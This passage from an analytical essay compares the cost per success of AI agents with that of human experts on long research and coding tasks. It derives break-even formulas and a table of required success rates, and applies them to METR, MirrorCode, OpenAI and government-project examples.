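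Ord had already divided the cost by the length of the task, so this argument answers worries about the total bill but not his. He and his critics disagree about whether the hourly cost rises from one model to the next, and the evidence since then mostly favours the critics. The later analysis of METR's tasks found that longer tasks cost no more relative to human labour. The $251 rebuild of the bioinformatics toolkit had an hourly cost of between 37 cents and $3.14, on a job many times as long as anything in Ord's chart.

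Ord's rising curve for a single model is harder to dispute, and it matters more to someone buying an answer today. A job well within a model's ability can cost very little, even if it would take a person months. At the edge of its ability, the same model may cost more than a person. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that a single run of one of the largest MirrorCode tasks took 19 days of unattended work and cost $2,600, which is only about 17 hours of human pay. But the best model solved just 56% of the benchmark, and no amount of spending is known to make it solve the rest.

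### When does the machine stop being cheaper?

The break-even point depends on how often the machine succeeds and how much human time each attempt uses. Suppose a person would need *T* hours at a wage of *w*, and would succeed with probability *q*. A machine attempt costs *m* for tokens and *h* hours of a person's time for directing and checking it, and succeeds with probability *p*. On average, one success costs wT / q with the person and (m + wh) / p with the machine. The machine is cheaper if

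p / q > m / (wT) + h / T.

The machine's success rate divided by the person's must exceed its token bill divided by the person's pay, plus the fraction of the person's hours it still uses. The table applies this test to an expert-year at $150 an hour, using both the log-based price of $8,500 and the $76,000 implied by OpenAI's usage in August.

| Human hours per attempt | Success rate needed at $8,500, as a share of the person's | Attempts the buyer can afford | Success rate needed at $76,000, as a share of the person's | Attempts the buyer can afford |
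|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 35 | 25% | 3.9 |
| 100 | 8% | 13 | 30% | 3.3 |
| 400 | 23% | 4.4 | 45% | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 53% | 1.9 | 75% | 1.3 |

The number of attempts is how many the machine can make for the cost of one attempt by the person. With no supervision at the log-based price, the machine can fail 34 times out of 35 and still match the cost per success of a person who always succeeds. If each attempt needs 400 hours of supervision, the machine has to succeed 23% as often as the person, and free tokens would lower that only to 20%.

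The 299 unsupervised agents in the earlier example do not break even. Each of their attempts costs 4.7% as much as the researcher's, counting the reviewer's week in both. Since the researcher succeeds 60% of the time, the agents would have to succeed 2.8% of the time to break even, but they succeed only 1% of the time.

OpenAI's tasks are much shorter, and its agents are probably well past break-even on many of them. At $150 an hour, a six-hour task costs $900 in human labor, assuming that a person always completes it. If an agent finishes 35% of such tasks, each attempt can cost up to $315 and still break even. Half an hour of checking costs $75, leaving $240 for tokens, which pays for more than six hours of running time at $38 an hour. But if directing and checking each attempt takes more than 2.1 hours, using the agent loses money even if tokens are free.

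The calculation for repeated attempts assumes that each one has the same chance, which fails on problems the model can never solve. A cautious buyer can avoid that assumption by letting the machine try once and giving the job to a person if it fails. The attempt costs m + wh and saves wT with probability *p*, so it is worth making if

p > (m + wh) / (wT).

This condition is the same as the earlier one if the person always succeeds. For an expert-year at the log-based price with 100 hours of supervision, one attempt is worth making if it has at least an 8% chance of success. A failed attempt costs $23,500 and delays the work by some weeks.

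For the government's whole project, one machine attempt costs $61.4 million and the human version costs $352 million. If every attempt needs its own experiments and review, the machine must be at least 17% as likely to succeed as the human team to match its cost per success. If reruns could reuse the large training runs, a lower success rate would be enough. The human team would also need twenty years, so for a government with a six-month deadline, the alternative to the machine may be no answer.

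These formulas count a failure only as wasted money. They leave out wrong answers that pass the review, which can cost much more than the research. The machine saves the government about $290 million. If it also raises the chance of wrongly approving a dangerous system by one percentage point, the expected damage exceeds the saving when such a mistake costs more than $29 billion.
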